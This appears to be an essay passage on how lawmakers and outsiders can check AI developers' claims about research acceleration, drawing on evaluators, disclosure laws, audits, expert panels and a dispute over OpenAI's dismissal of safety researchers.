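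The News International reports that on 29 November the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. He was speaking to the Financial Times about the release of four models in five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, writes that AI systems now help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

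The two statements sound contradictory but could both be true. Three of the four models came out after Argon, so he may have had newer evidence. He may also have been answering a different question. Suppose a lab's score on a capability index rises by 10 points in one year. The next year, the easy ideas are used up, so its researchers alone would add only 7 points, but AI adds another 3. The score has again risen by 10, so progress has not sped up, but AI was a major factor in it.

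Figures about code don't settle the matter either. The share of the lab's code changes with about 75 per cent AI involvement rose from nearly 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, yet around 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Faster coding speeds up a project only to the extent that coding was holding it up:

new duration = time spent on everything else + coding time ÷ how many times faster the coding is

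Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent coding and six spent waiting for experiments to run. AI that codes four times as fast would cut the coding to one week and the whole project to seven. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks.

People outside the company disagree on the answer. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The futurist Ramez Naam had made a sceptical case two months earlier in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The company's commercial position also complicates the question. In August, as Kavukcuoglu took over, SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and put its odds of catching up at zero.

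Suppose Ruth has to vote on a law about this and wants to know which statement to rely on. Goldman's five kinds of evidence leave her with the following:

| Kind of evidence | What Ruth has | What she lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | A long safety report and news accounts of an interview | An exchange in which the report's writers and Kavukcuoglu answer each other |
| Agreement by other experts | METR's tests of public models, and sceptics such as Naam | Anyone outside the company who has measured how fast its research is going |
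| Credentials | Both statements come from people who know the lab's work better than any outsider | Someone who knows it equally well and doesn't work there |
| Interests | A reason to play down acceleration in October, and a reason to play up momentum in November | A way to tell whether either reason affected what the company said |
| Track record | The lab's earlier models and safety reports | Earlier statements about the speed of its research that later evidence has settled |

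The row on interests doesn't help Ruth judge which statement is closer to the truth, because she can use it to explain away either one. A finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report could have brought calls for stricter safeguards, while a new chief whom analysts had just written off had a strong reason to advertise progress.

Google DeepMind could produce the missing evidence by randomly assigning comparable projects to teams with and without AI help, recording how long each took, and letting an outside evaluator examine the records. The drawback is that some teams would have to work without their best tools. A mathematician who doubted the Riemann proof could download the files and check them in Lean, but Ruth can only wait for the company to run such a trial and publish the results.

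### Facts that do not rest on a developer's word

Outside evaluators come closest to giving Ruth what she lacks. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Because the institute ran its own tests, nobody has to take OpenAI's word for these results. But OpenAI relied on safeguards meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests when it released a version to the public, and a test of what the model can do doesn't show whether those safeguards work.

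Evaluators also tend to test finished models, which is a poor way to learn about a company's research. Google DeepMind's report on Argon has separate sections on independent external testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none for the finding that AI is not accelerating research.

Laws can force AI developers to disclose some facts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's law will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to report such incidents within 72 hours. These reports still come from the developer. The threat of penalties discourages silence and lies, though perhaps not enough. New York's maximum fine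 for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. Incident reports are also designed for sudden events like the Hugging Face break-in, so a gradual speed-up in research may never trigger one.

Audits could cover more, because an auditor can examine a company's records as well as its products. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. How useful these audits are will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and on what the auditors may see. For example, an auditor could find that a company followed its own safety framework without telling Ruth how fast the company's research is going.

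The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 experts assess the published research on what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks. The United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 for a similar purpose. Neither panel exists to test models, but both could give lawmakers who disagree about policy something like Fogelin's record book, a reference that nobody in the argument controls. If both panels rely on the same developers' reports, however, their agreement adds little to what those reports already contain.

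### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators and auditors need people inside a company to tell them where to look and what a record means. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how easily they can lose that help. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

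The three researchers give a different account. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak says the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and says he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor advanced AI systems. According to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Chan reports that Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

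An outsider can't decide between these accounts without reading the policies and the messages, and OpenAI has not said specifically what the researchers did wrong. Companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that a careless email could expose, and a well-meaning researcher can break a sensible rule. But a company that wanted to discourage frank conversations with an evaluator could also describe those conversations as mishandling information. Here too the developer holds most of the evidence, though the three researchers know what they sent.

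The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whichever account is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter in which the three warned OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies that statements about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". That is the researchers' own impression, and they have a stake in it. But an employee who doesn't know which messages to METR Korbak was fired for has an obvious reason to send fewer. The next METR report might then be accurate but omit something that a less nervous engineer would have mentioned.

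Whistleblower laws cover only part of this. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess the most serious risks if they report a grave danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients. Most of what an evaluator learns from staff is also too routine to report to the attorney general, such as which log to open or why a test failed. A written agreement between developer and evaluator could protect these conversations better by stating in advance what staff may share, so that an engineer would know whether she could answer a question from METR.
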